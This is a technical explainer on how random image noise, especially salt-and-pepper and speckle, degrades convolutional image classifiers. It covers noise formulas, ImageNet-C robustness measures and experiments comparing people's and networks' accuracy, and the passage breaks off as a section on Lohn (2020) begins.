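# Why noise breaks deep image classifiers: salt-and-pepper and speckle noise as hard cases

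## Image noise, convolutional networks and how robustness is measured

Image noise is random variation in the brightness or colour of a picture that does not come from the scene. Camera sensors produce it in dim light, faulty hardware and transmission errors produce other forms, and researchers add it on purpose to test software that interprets images. Much of that software uses convolutional neural networks, which take in the pixel values of a photograph and, after training on many labelled examples, return a label such as "teapot". These networks can be very accurate on clean photographs, but many lose a large part of that accuracy on noisy ones, often at noise levels that barely trouble a human viewer.

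In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) showed VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of learned weights, a photograph of a Persian cat, and it gave the right label. When they added a little random noise, with a standard deviation of about 7 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, VGG-16 returned "chow-chow", a breed of dog, though a person still sees a cat. They also tested four networks on 10,000 photographs with noise of increasing strength, and at a standard deviation of 90 the average accuracy was below 20%. They judged that people could still recognise those pictures easily, but did not test this with human subjects.

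### Kinds of noise

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The formulas below use these values divided by 255, so they range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). In the formulas, x is the original value, x′ is the noisy one, and clip(v) replaces any v below 0 with 0 and any v above 1 with 1.

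Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to each pixel:

x′ = clip(x + n), where n comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Heat in the sensor and random fluctuations in its circuits produce noise of roughly this form. It is most visible in dim light, when the camera has to amplify a weak signal.

Uniform noise has the same additive form with a different distribution:

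x′ = clip(x + u), where u is equally likely to fall anywhere between −w and w.

Uniform noise of width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, so a width of 0.35 is about as strong as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2. Strong uniform noise is mainly a laboratory tool. The nearest physical source is the rounding of continuous light levels to 256 steps, which gives a width of about 0.002, far too small to see.

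Salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixels instead of adding to them:

x′ = 0 with probability p/2, x′ = 1 with probability p/2, and x′ = x otherwise.

Transmission errors, dead or stuck sensor elements and faulty memory can cause salt-and-pepper noise. It leaves most pixels unchanged but completely destroys the original values of the rest.

Impulse noise is the colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, applying the same rule to the red, green and blue values separately, so a grey pixel may turn pink or green instead of white or black. Usage varies. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, 2017) treats the two terms as synonyms and writes the formula channel by channel, while Albumentations, a software library for altering training images, picks the pixels once and overwrites all three channels together. The choice affects how many pixels are altered. If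 each channel independently has probability p of an extreme value, the share of pixels with at least one altered channel is 1 − (1 − p)³. At p = 0.27, that is 61% of pixels, compared with 27% when all three channels are overwritten together.

Speckle noise scales with the brightness of the pixel:

x′ = clip(x + x·n), where n again comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The disturbance therefore has standard deviation σx before clipping, so a black pixel cannot change. Speckle arises when an instrument such as a laser or radar illuminates a rough surface with coherent waves and the reflections interfere with one another. In real radar and ultrasound images, neighbouring pixels share the same grain, but the formula does not model this. Software also differs in how it draws n. The Python imaging library scikit-image (in *skimage.util*) uses a bell curve, while MATLAB's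 function, according to MathWorks, uses a uniform distribution with a default variance of 0.05. With that default, n stays within about ±0.39, so no pixel drops below 61% of its original brightness. A bell curve of equal variance has no such floor.

Clipping has little effect at low noise levels, but at high levels it changes the image systematically. When Gaussian noise with σ = 0.38 is added to a black region, clipping sets the negative values to 0 and keeps the positive ones, so the region's average brightness rises from 0 to about 0.15. White regions darken by the same amount. Strong Gaussian noise therefore lowers contrast as well as adding grain. With strong speckle noise, clipping darkens the brightest regions, while black regions stay black.

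### A row of ten pixels

An example row has five dark pixels of value 0.10 followed by five bright ones of value 0.80. For speckle with σ = 0.5, the dark pixels receive the random draws 0.4, −0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, and the bright pixels receive the same five draws so that the two halves are comparable. Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 0.2 alters two of the ten pixels on average. In this example, it turns the second pixel white and the ninth black.

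| Pixel | Original | Speckle draw n | After speckle | Change | After salt-and-pepper | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.14 | +0.04 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.6 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.3 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.17 | +0.07 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.12) | +0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
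| 7 | 0.80 | −0.6 | 0.32 | −0.48 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.88 | +0.08 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.80 | −0.3 | 0.56 | −0.24 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.36) | +0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Speckle changes every pixel, by an average of 0.04 in the dark half and 0.24 in the bright half. Without clipping, the changes in the bright half would be exactly eight times those in the dark half, because the original pixel values are 0.80 and 0.10. Salt-and-pepper noise changes two pixels by a large amount and leaves the other eight unchanged.

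The average absolute change is similar in the two rows, 0.14 for speckle and 0.17 for salt-and-pepper. But engineers often square the changes before adding them, and by that measure the salt-and-pepper total is nearly four times the speckle total. Because no single scale defines when two types of noise are equally strong, any claim that one type is harder than another depends on how the experimenter matched them.

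Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, matched noise types by structural similarity, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Across 200 dog photographs, the index averaged 0.5 at about σ = 0.09 for Gaussian noise, σ = 0.23 for speckle and p = 0.05 for salt-and-pepper. Speckle therefore needed a σ about two and a half times the Gaussian one to lower the index by the same amount.

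### What a convolutional classifier computes

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter that detects a vertical edge can do so anywhere in the image. Rectification then sets negative results to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling shrinks the resulting map, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

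A network stacks many such layers. Filters in later layers take the outputs of earlier ones as their input, and so can combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. The last layer produces one score per class, a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the label. Training adjusts all the weights, step by step, in the direction that reduces errors on the labelled images. (VGG, Inception and Xception, three families of network that recur in research on noise, differ mainly in how they arrange and combine their filters.)

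Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each filter's outputs and divide by a standard deviation to keep the values in a steady range for later layers. The layer estimates these statistics during training and keeps them fixed afterwards. Noise in a photograph changes the mean and spread of the filter outputs, so the fixed statistics can normalise them incorrectly.

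The row of ten pixels is enough to show how noise enters a convolutional network. The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. We apply it to the row, rectify the nine results, and keep the largest in each group of three.

| Row | Left group | Middle group | Right group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Speckle | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

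In the clean row, the filter responds to the real edge, where dark meets bright. Speckle adds a false edge on the bright side and almost nothing on the dark side. After salt-and-pepper noise, the real edge is the weakest of the three. Dodge and Karam say pooling makes a network more robust to noise in its filter responses, but here keeping the maximum passes the false edges on. A trained network has many filters, most of them larger than two pixels, which can average away some of the noise, so the toy row does not show how much accuracy a real network will lose.

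### ImageNet and its noisy copy

Most of the evidence on noise comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Clean accuracy means top-1 accuracy on undistorted images, and the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

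Early researchers each chose their own noise types and levels, which made results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) proposed a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. The only noise types among the 15 are Gaussian, impulse and shot noise. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of brightness. Speckle noise is in a separate set of four extra corruptions, meant for tuning a method before the final test. Neither set includes salt-and-pepper noise in the strict sense, where whole pixels turn black or white. Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on the test corruptions, because a network's accuracy on corruptions it was trained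 on is weak evidence of how well it would handle new ones.

YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code with the strength at each severity. For images of ordinary ImageNet size the settings are:

| Noise | Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot | mean photon count at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
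| Impulse | p per colour channel | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Speckle | σ | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The noise that made a classifier label the Persian cat a chow-chow had a σ of about 0.03 on this scale, well below severity 1. Dodge and Karam's networks fell below 20% accuracy at a σ of about 0.35, close to severity 5.

### Measures of robustness

The accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against noise severity, is the fullest record of an experiment. It shows the severity at which a network starts to fail and how quickly its accuracy then drops. But many curves are hard to compare at once, and if two networks' curves cross, their ranking depends on the severity chosen.

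Hendrycks and Dietterich reduce the curve to one number per corruption. Let E₁ to E₅ be a network's top-1 error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the baseline. Then

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

usually as a percentage. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. Because AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition, a network's scores on two types of noise show how far it has improved on AlexNet in each, and do not by themselves show which noise causes more mistakes.

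A network that does well on clean images starts with an advantage on this measure, whatever the noise then does to it. The relative corruption error removes the head start by subtracting the clean error rates, E₀ and A₀:

relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)].

The two can disagree, as these invented error rates show.

| Network | Clean error | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
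|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Network P | 40 | 50, 55, 60, 70, 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Network Q | 20 | 30, 42, 58, 72, 88 | 73 | 112 |

Network Q has the lower corruption error, since its errors sum to 290 against 315 for P. But Q's error rises from 20% to 88% while P's rises from 40% to 80%, and Q is worse at severities 4 and 5. Q is therefore the better choice for light noise and P for heavy noise.

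Real networks behave this way too. On Gaussian noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich give VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, a corruption error of 89 and a relative corruption error of 114. AlexNet's error rises 45 points, from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 88.6% under Gaussian noise. VGG-19's error rises 51 points, from 27.6% to about 79%, so it loses more accuracy than AlexNet even though it still makes fewer mistakes on the noisy images.

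The relative measure is also biased, because a more accurate network has more accuracy to lose. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 percentage points, and VGG-19 can lose 72.4. A relative score somewhat above 100 is therefore weak evidence that the more accurate network's features are more fragile.

Sometimes corruption error and relative corruption error improve together, which makes a gain in robustness clear. Hendrycks (2021) lists ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with a clean error of 23.9% and a corruption error of 80 on Gaussian noise. A version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, has nearly the same clean error, 22.4%, but a corruption error of 61. Its relative corruption error works out at about 70, compared with 104 for the ordinary version, a gain too large to be explained by better clean accuracy.

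### Random noise and adversarial perturbations

All the noise described so far is random, and adding it requires no knowledge of the network. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change to an image computed to make a particular network fail. In a common method, an attacker with access to the network's weights calculates how each pixel value affects the class scores, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours a wrong class, and repeats. The resulting change can be invisible to people.

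Robustness to random noise is an average, the probability that the network correctly classifies a randomly corrupted image, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, whether any change below a given size would cause an error.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared Gaussian noise and a computed perturbation on a single photograph of a panda. They measured each change by its length, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. In the row of ten pixels, the speckle has length 0.62 and the salt-and-pepper noise 1.20. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08, the lowest ImageNet-C severity, had a typical length of 31.4 on the panda picture and made the network answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of random draws. A computed perturbation of length 0.189, about 166 times shorter, produced an error every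 time. Spread evenly over the picture, it would shift each value by roughly an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

Such a gap is expected from the geometry. An image of this size has some 150,000 pixel values, each of which can change independently. Random noise is spread over all of them, while only a few combinations of changes push the image towards a wrong label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, if the boundary between classes is nearly flat, a change in a random direction must typically be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, where d is the number of values. For 150,000 values, √d is close to 400.

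Researchers don't always follow these definitions. Hosseini and colleagues call their images with impulse noise a form of adversarial example because they raised the noise density in steps of five percentage points until Google's service returned unrelated labels. By the definitions above, this is random noise, because they searched only for a sufficient amount of it and chance alone decided which pixels changed. They also needed no knowledge of the network behind the service.

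## Experiments that show people and networks the same noisy images

Noise destroys part of the information in a photograph, so every observer must lose some accuracy. Comparing a network with people on the same noisy images helps show how much of the network's loss is a weakness. Dodge and Karam tested only networks in 2016, but in 2017 they and a group at the University of Tübingen separately published experiments that gave people and networks the same noisy images.

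### The Tübingen method

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are poor answer options for people. More than a hundred are dog breeds, and most people who see a German shepherd call it a dog. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, therefore used 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, clock, knife, oven and keyboard). Each trial took 2.2 seconds.

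1. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds.
2. The photograph appears for 200 milliseconds.
3. A mask, which is a patch of strong random noise, replaces it for 200 milliseconds.
4. Sixteen icons appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the participant clicks on one, guessing if unsure.

A missing answer counts as wrong, but participants failed to answer in only 1.2% of trials. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/16, or 6.25%.

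The short exposure and the mask are there to make the comparison fair. The networks in these experiments pass an image through their layers once, from first to last. The brain also has feedback connections, through which later stages of vision influence earlier ones, and feedback takes time. The mask cuts the processing of the photograph short. Its strength falls as spatial frequency rises. (Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image, so fine detail is high frequency and broad shape is low.)

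The networks still produce 1,000 probabilities, which the researchers have to convert into one of the 16 answers. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) use WordNet, a database of how word meanings relate, to find which ImageNet classes belong to each category, such as kinds of dog or kinds of bottle. They add up the softmax probabilities within each category, ignore classes that belong to none of the 16, and take the category with the largest sum. Suppose a network gives 0.12 to German shepherd, 0.10 to border collie, 0.08 to golden retriever and 0.20 to wine bottle. Its most probable class is wine bottle, but its answer is "dog", by 0.30 to 0.20. Confusing one breed with another therefore does not count as an error.

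### Uniform noise

In the 2017 noise test, five students, one of them an author of the paper, each classified 1,280 greyscale photographs, 160 at each of eight noise levels. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the first of the Inception family.

| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | 5.4 |
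| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | 50.7 |

VGG-16 starts nine points ahead of people and ends 31 points behind them.

Noise with a width of 0.1 was stronger relative to the picture than it would have been at full contrast. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) explain that they first cut each picture's contrast to 30%, with the formula x′ = 0.3x + 0.35. Black becomes 0.35 and white becomes 0.65, which leaves room to add noise up to a width of 0.35 without clipping. A width of 0.1 at 30% contrast has the same noise-to-signal ratio as a width of 0.33 at full contrast. This is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.19, close to severity 3 for Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

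The low contrast probably also partly explains the modest human score without noise. In a separate test at full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between about 91% and 94%. When Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast without adding noise, people beat AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not VGG-16. So at least for VGG-16, noise causes a difficulty that low contrast alone does not.

Another measure of the gap is how much noise brings each observer down to the same accuracy. To compare mistakes fairly, the researchers looked for these noise levels, accepting differences in accuracy of up to five points.

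| Accuracy reached | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 46% | width 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| about 17% | width 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

People tolerated roughly three to six times as much noise as the networks. This ratio is more useful than the number of points lost at one width, which depends heavily on the width chosen.

### One answer for almost every picture

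As the noise grew, each network increasingly gave a single answer. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.32% of the images and GoogLeNet for 85.71%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.50%. Each category had the same number of images, so a good classifier would have given each answer about 6% of the time.

Accuracy alone cannot reveal this. A network that always answers "bottle" scores 6.25%, and so does one that picks at random. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the answers,

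H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₆ log₂ p₁₆),

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of answers that go to each category. If all 16 shares are equal, H is 4 bits, the maximum. If one category takes every answer, H is 0. With 92.32% of its answers on "bottle", AlexNet could have reached at most about 0.7 bits, even if it had spread its remaining answers evenly. At widths of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0 bits. People kept spreading their answers over the categories even when they were mostly guessing.

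The networks' most frequent answers do not match the category frequencies in the ImageNet training set, so the networks do not seem to be defaulting to the most common training category. The rule for adding up probabilities does not explain "bottle" either. If a network spread its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes, the rule would return "dog", because that category contains so many classes. The rule might contribute to VGG-16's preference, but it makes the other two networks' preferences harder to explain. The most frequent answer also changes with the type of distortion, which suggests that the noise pattern itself influences the answer. Geirhos and colleagues hypothesise that networks may treat the noise as part of the object and its texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object, but their experiment did not test this.

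In 2018 the same group extended the comparison to twelve kinds of image alteration and 82,880 human trials, using VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers. People and networks did about equally well on small colour changes. People were slightly better when the researchers lowered the contrast or scrambled some of the frequency content, and much better under uniform noise, blur, rotation and several other distortions. The human results for uniform noise came from the 2017 experiment, so they do not confirm it independently. However, ResNet-152 also classified nearly every picture with strong uniform noise as "bottle", so the problem remained even with many more layers.

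### Gaussian noise at the viewer's own pace

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) gave people a harder task but more time. They recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped one who scored only 8% on clean images. The participants had to distinguish ten dog breeds. They first looked through 25 example photographs of each breed and could view them again while answering. On clean photographs they took a median of six seconds and averaged 92.9% correct.

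The networks were VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, each with a new final layer trained on the same example photographs. People and networks were about equally accurate on clean images. With Gaussian noise, people were clearly more accurate, even than networks that Dodge and Karam had fine-tuned on noisy images. Geirhos and colleagues later trained networks from scratch on one distortion at a time, and these networks beat people on that distortion. Under heavy distortion, the original networks classified most images as one or two breeds, much like the "bottle" answers in the Tübingen experiments.

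Dodge and Karam also tested blur. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. The networks' greater difficulty with noise therefore can't be explained simply by noisy pictures being harder to read than blurred ones.

Their procedure has a small bias in favour of people. The researchers first showed each image with its strongest noise. If the participant named the right breed, they assumed that the participant would also succeed at every weaker level. If not, they showed the image again later with less noise. The networks went through the same sequence, but a person who makes a new guess at each level, with a 10% chance each time, has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, while a network that returns the same breed every time stays at 10%. The bias disappears at the strongest level because everyone has only one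 attempt there.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tested only networks on salt-and-pepper noise. Based on informal comparisons, they expected people to do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested object recognition in 146 children and teenagers aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, across three experiments. They were mainly interested in children, because a young child has seen far less of the world than an adult. The salt-and-pepper experiment included 48 of the children and three of the adults.

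A version of the Tübingen method, adapted so that four-year-olds could manage it, kept each photograph on screen for 300 milliseconds instead of 200. Participants then pointed to an icon on a laminated sheet, with no time limit, and the experimenter entered the answer. The children played a character, such as a spy or a detective, who was training to recognise things quickly, and they could stop after every 20 images. The pictures were greyscale, with noise levels of p = 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.35.

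The five networks differ mainly in how many images they had trained on. VGG-19 and ResNeXt used standard ImageNet, BiT-M a collection about ten times larger, and SWSL and SWAG hundreds of millions and billions of images. Huber and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Observer | Training images | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4 to 6 | – | 70.6% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 30.6% |
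| Ages 7 to 9 | – | 90.7% | 70.7% | 66.1% | 45.4% |
| Ages 10 to 12 | – | 93.0% | 72.3% | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| Ages 13 to 15 | – | 94.4% | 78.4% | 73.4% | 50.9% |
| Adults | – | 95.8% | 83.8% | 71.7% | 52.9% |
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 97.5% | 15.0% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 98.8% | 70.0% | 28.8% | 7.5% |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 98.8% | 90.0% | 78.8% | 58.8% |
| SWSL | 940 million | 100% | 90.0% | 71.3% | 47.5% |
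| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 76.3% |

Each human figure is based on 240 to 470 answers, and each network figure on only 80. By the usual formula, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for the youngest group at p = 0.35 and up to 11 points for a network. (The margins Huber and colleagues report are less than half as wide as their own formula gives.) So neither the small rise among the youngest children between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 nor BiT-M's six-point lead over adults at p = 0.35 is meaningful.

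VGG-19's drop in accuracy is far outside any such margin. Replacing a tenth of the pixels with black or white (p = 0.1) cut its accuracy from 97.5% to 15.0%, while adults lost 12 points. ResNeXt, a later design trained on the same images, handled p = 0.1 but was near chance at p = 0.35.

Huber and colleagues conclude that even 4- to 6-year-olds outperform networks trained on standard ImageNet. The table supports this at p = 0.2 and 0.35. At p = 0.1, the children outperformed only VGG-19. They scored 56.1%, while ResNeXt scored 70.0%.

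The youngest children were also less accurate on clean pictures, mostly because of a few categories. Across the clean images of two experiments, they recognised 36% of the clocks and adults 97%, but the two groups were nearly equal on airplanes. Dividing each score by the same group's clean score separates this difference from the effect of noise. At p = 0.2, the youngest children kept 82% of their clean accuracy and adults 75%. At p = 0.35, the children kept 43% and adults 55%. Resistance to moderate noise therefore seems to develop by about age five, and resistance to heavy noise seems to improve somewhat after that.

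Huber and colleagues roughly estimated how many images a child has seen, to check whether people resist noise only because they have had more practice than networks. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and moves its gaze some 2.56 times a second, which gives 254 million glances. Because many consecutive glances show nearly the same scene, they counted one new image for every 3 to 24 glances, which leaves between 11 and 85 million images. VGG-19's training went through its 1.28 million photographs 74 times, or 95 million presentations. Child and network had received a similar number of images, yet at p = 0.2 the child recognises 58% of the pictures and VGG-19 about 6%. The comparison is loose, since a child sees a continuous moving world, chooses where to look and can touch things, but it counts against the idea that practice alone explains people's advantage.

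None of these experiments showed people speckle noise or images from ImageNet-C, so they provide no human baseline for the claim that speckle is especially hard for networks. The closest thing to a human result at ImageNet-C strength is a remark by Dodge and Karam that people remained highly accurate at a standard deviation of 100 in the preliminary tests used to choose their noise range. That is 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, just above the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. However, their participants had only ten breeds to choose from, so this does not establish how well people would do with 1,000 classes.

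### How fair the comparisons are

In the 2018 laboratory set-up, people viewed small images in which 256 pixels spanned 3 degrees of the visual field, about the width of two fingers at arm's length. Each pixel covered 0.7 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Standard 20/20 vision resolves details of about 1 arcminute, so the optics of the eye blend neighbouring noise pixels before the receptors in the retina respond to them. Averaging n independent noise values divides their standard deviation by √n, so blending four pixels would halve the noise but hardly change the outline of a truck 150 pixels long. A network receives every pixel separately, so its input does not undergo this noise reduction.

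A rough calculation suggests that blur explains only part of people's advantage over the networks. At about 46% accuracy, people tolerated 3.5 times as much noise as VGG-16. For blur alone to account for this, it would have to average about 12 pixels, a patch some 2.5 arcminutes across, but people with normal sight see finer detail than that. The factor for AlexNet is nearly 6, which would require averaging about 34 pixels. The Tübingen group kept the display size fixed, so their results don't show how much of the human advantage comes from display size. Enlarging the pictures for people, or slightly blurring them for the networks, would test this directly.

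Several other conditions put people at a disadvantage. They had 200 milliseconds per picture. The noise levels were also mixed at random, which Geirhos and colleagues say probably lowered human scores, because people do better when they know what to expect. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on the clean versions. But the networks were at a disadvantage in one respect, because they received only the central 224 by 224 pixels of pictures that people saw at 256 by 256.

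Five observers are few by the standards of most psychology, and in Tübingen all five were students. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) argue in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that a few people doing many trials on a calibrated screen, at a controlled distance and without distractions, give better data than a crowd working at home. This is easy to accept for the older networks, because the difference between a loss of 46 points and a loss of 5 is too large to depend on which observers took part. The argument is weaker for close results. Huber and colleagues tested only three adults, too few to settle whether BiT-M or the average adult is better at salt-and-pepper noise.

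Huber and colleagues' choice of pictures also favoured people. To avoid discouraging the children, they used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, and they did not select for photographs that networks find easy.

The way images are chosen can reverse a result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes such a case. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs step by step until most people no longer recognised the object, then measured how sharply recognition fell at the last step. It fell by 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for algorithms, which they took as evidence that human vision uses features the algorithms lack. But in later work that the paper also describes, a machine chose the crops, and recognition fell more sharply for the network than for people.

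Choosing photographs that suited people probably widened their lead over VGG-19 and ResNeXt on salt-and-pepper noise, but it is unlikely to have created that lead, since both networks scored above 97% on the same photographs without noise. It also makes SWAG's lead over adults more convincing.

### Networks trained on far more images

At p = 0.2, VGG-19 is at chance, while BiT-M and SWSL are level with adults and SWAG is 25 points above them. Geirhos and colleagues found the same improvement on a larger scale in 2021. They showed 17 sets of altered images to 90 people and 52 networks, giving the same images to several people to compare answers image by image. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise.

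The largest improvement came from training on more images, even with a standard convolutional design. Vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another instead of sliding filters across it, did better than standard convolutional networks when both were trained on about a million images. Training on 14 million improved the transformers further.

SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images, did unusually well on uniform noise, although its training images had no added noise, only random crops, colour changes and blur. When the researchers used the same changes in ordinary training with labels, the networks did just as well, so the gain came from the altered images, not from learning without labels. Training against adversarial (worst-case) perturbations generally made networks more vulnerable to random image degradations, and stronger training made them more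 vulnerable still.

These results don't explain why training on more images helps. Very large web collections contain pictures of every quality, so the training data may have included some noisy photographs. If so, part of the improvement would come from familiarity with noise rather than a general ability to recognise objects despite it. Geirhos and colleagues raise a similar possibility about greyscale and low-contrast images for CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. SWAG's score is also harder to interpret because SWAG needs larger inputs. Huber and colleagues enlarged the pictures for it by interpolation, which spreads each noisy pixel over several input values.

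SWAG scored 76.3% at p = 0.35, compared with 52.9% for adults, and because it dates from 2022, networks can now do at least that well. On this evidence, networks no longer trail people in accuracy on uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, at least when people see the images only briefly. People might do better with more time, which could shrink the networks' lead.

### Different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Counting how often they are both right or both wrong is not enough to detect this, because accurate observers agree most of the time anyway. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa:

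κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Here o is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If their accuracies are a and b, then e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images. Two observers who are each 95% accurate and never fail on the same image agree on 90% of images, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so κ is about −0.05.

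On salt-and-pepper images, Huber and colleagues found that agreement (κ) averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups, but only 0.127 between people and networks. So a four-year-old and an adult tend to find the same noisy images difficult, while a network has trouble with different ones. Agreement among people rose as the noise increased.

Low accuracy explains part of this difference. VGG-19 was near chance at p = 0.2, and both VGG-19 and ResNeXt were near chance at p = 0.35. When a network is right only by luck, it succeeds on arbitrary pictures, so its κ with any person will be close to 0. Including such cases brings the average down to 0.127. Comparing people only with the networks that still recognise the pictures would better test whether those networks do so in the same way as people.

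The 2021 experiments come closer to that because so many of the networks were accurate. On five of the 17 image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes. This was not true of the other 12 sets, which include uniform noise and on which the best networks beat people. Geirhos and colleagues found that the mistakes of CLIP and SWSL came close to those of people on sketches, but a large gap remained on those 12 sets.

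They suspect the training images are responsible. Networks with quite different designs, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, make similar mistakes after training on the same collection, while networks of the same design make less similar mistakes after training on two very different collections. That would happen if each collection has its own shortcuts, features that predict the label in those photographs but that a person would not use. It would also fit the low agreement among Huber's five networks, whose average κ with one another never rose above 0.18, since most of them had trained on different collections.

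A network's accuracy on noisy images is a poor guide to whether it recognises them the way people do. Newer networks are more accurate, but only comparing their mistakes with people's, picture by picture, can show whether those mistakes have become more human.

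## Tests that rank noise types: are salt-and-pepper and speckle harder?

To rank noise types, an experimenter has to decide how much of one type counts as the same amount of another. Lohn (2020) decided this by judgement in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. Lohn wanted to see how quickly classifiers lose accuracy as images depart from their training data, as part of an argument about certifying AI for safety-critical uses.

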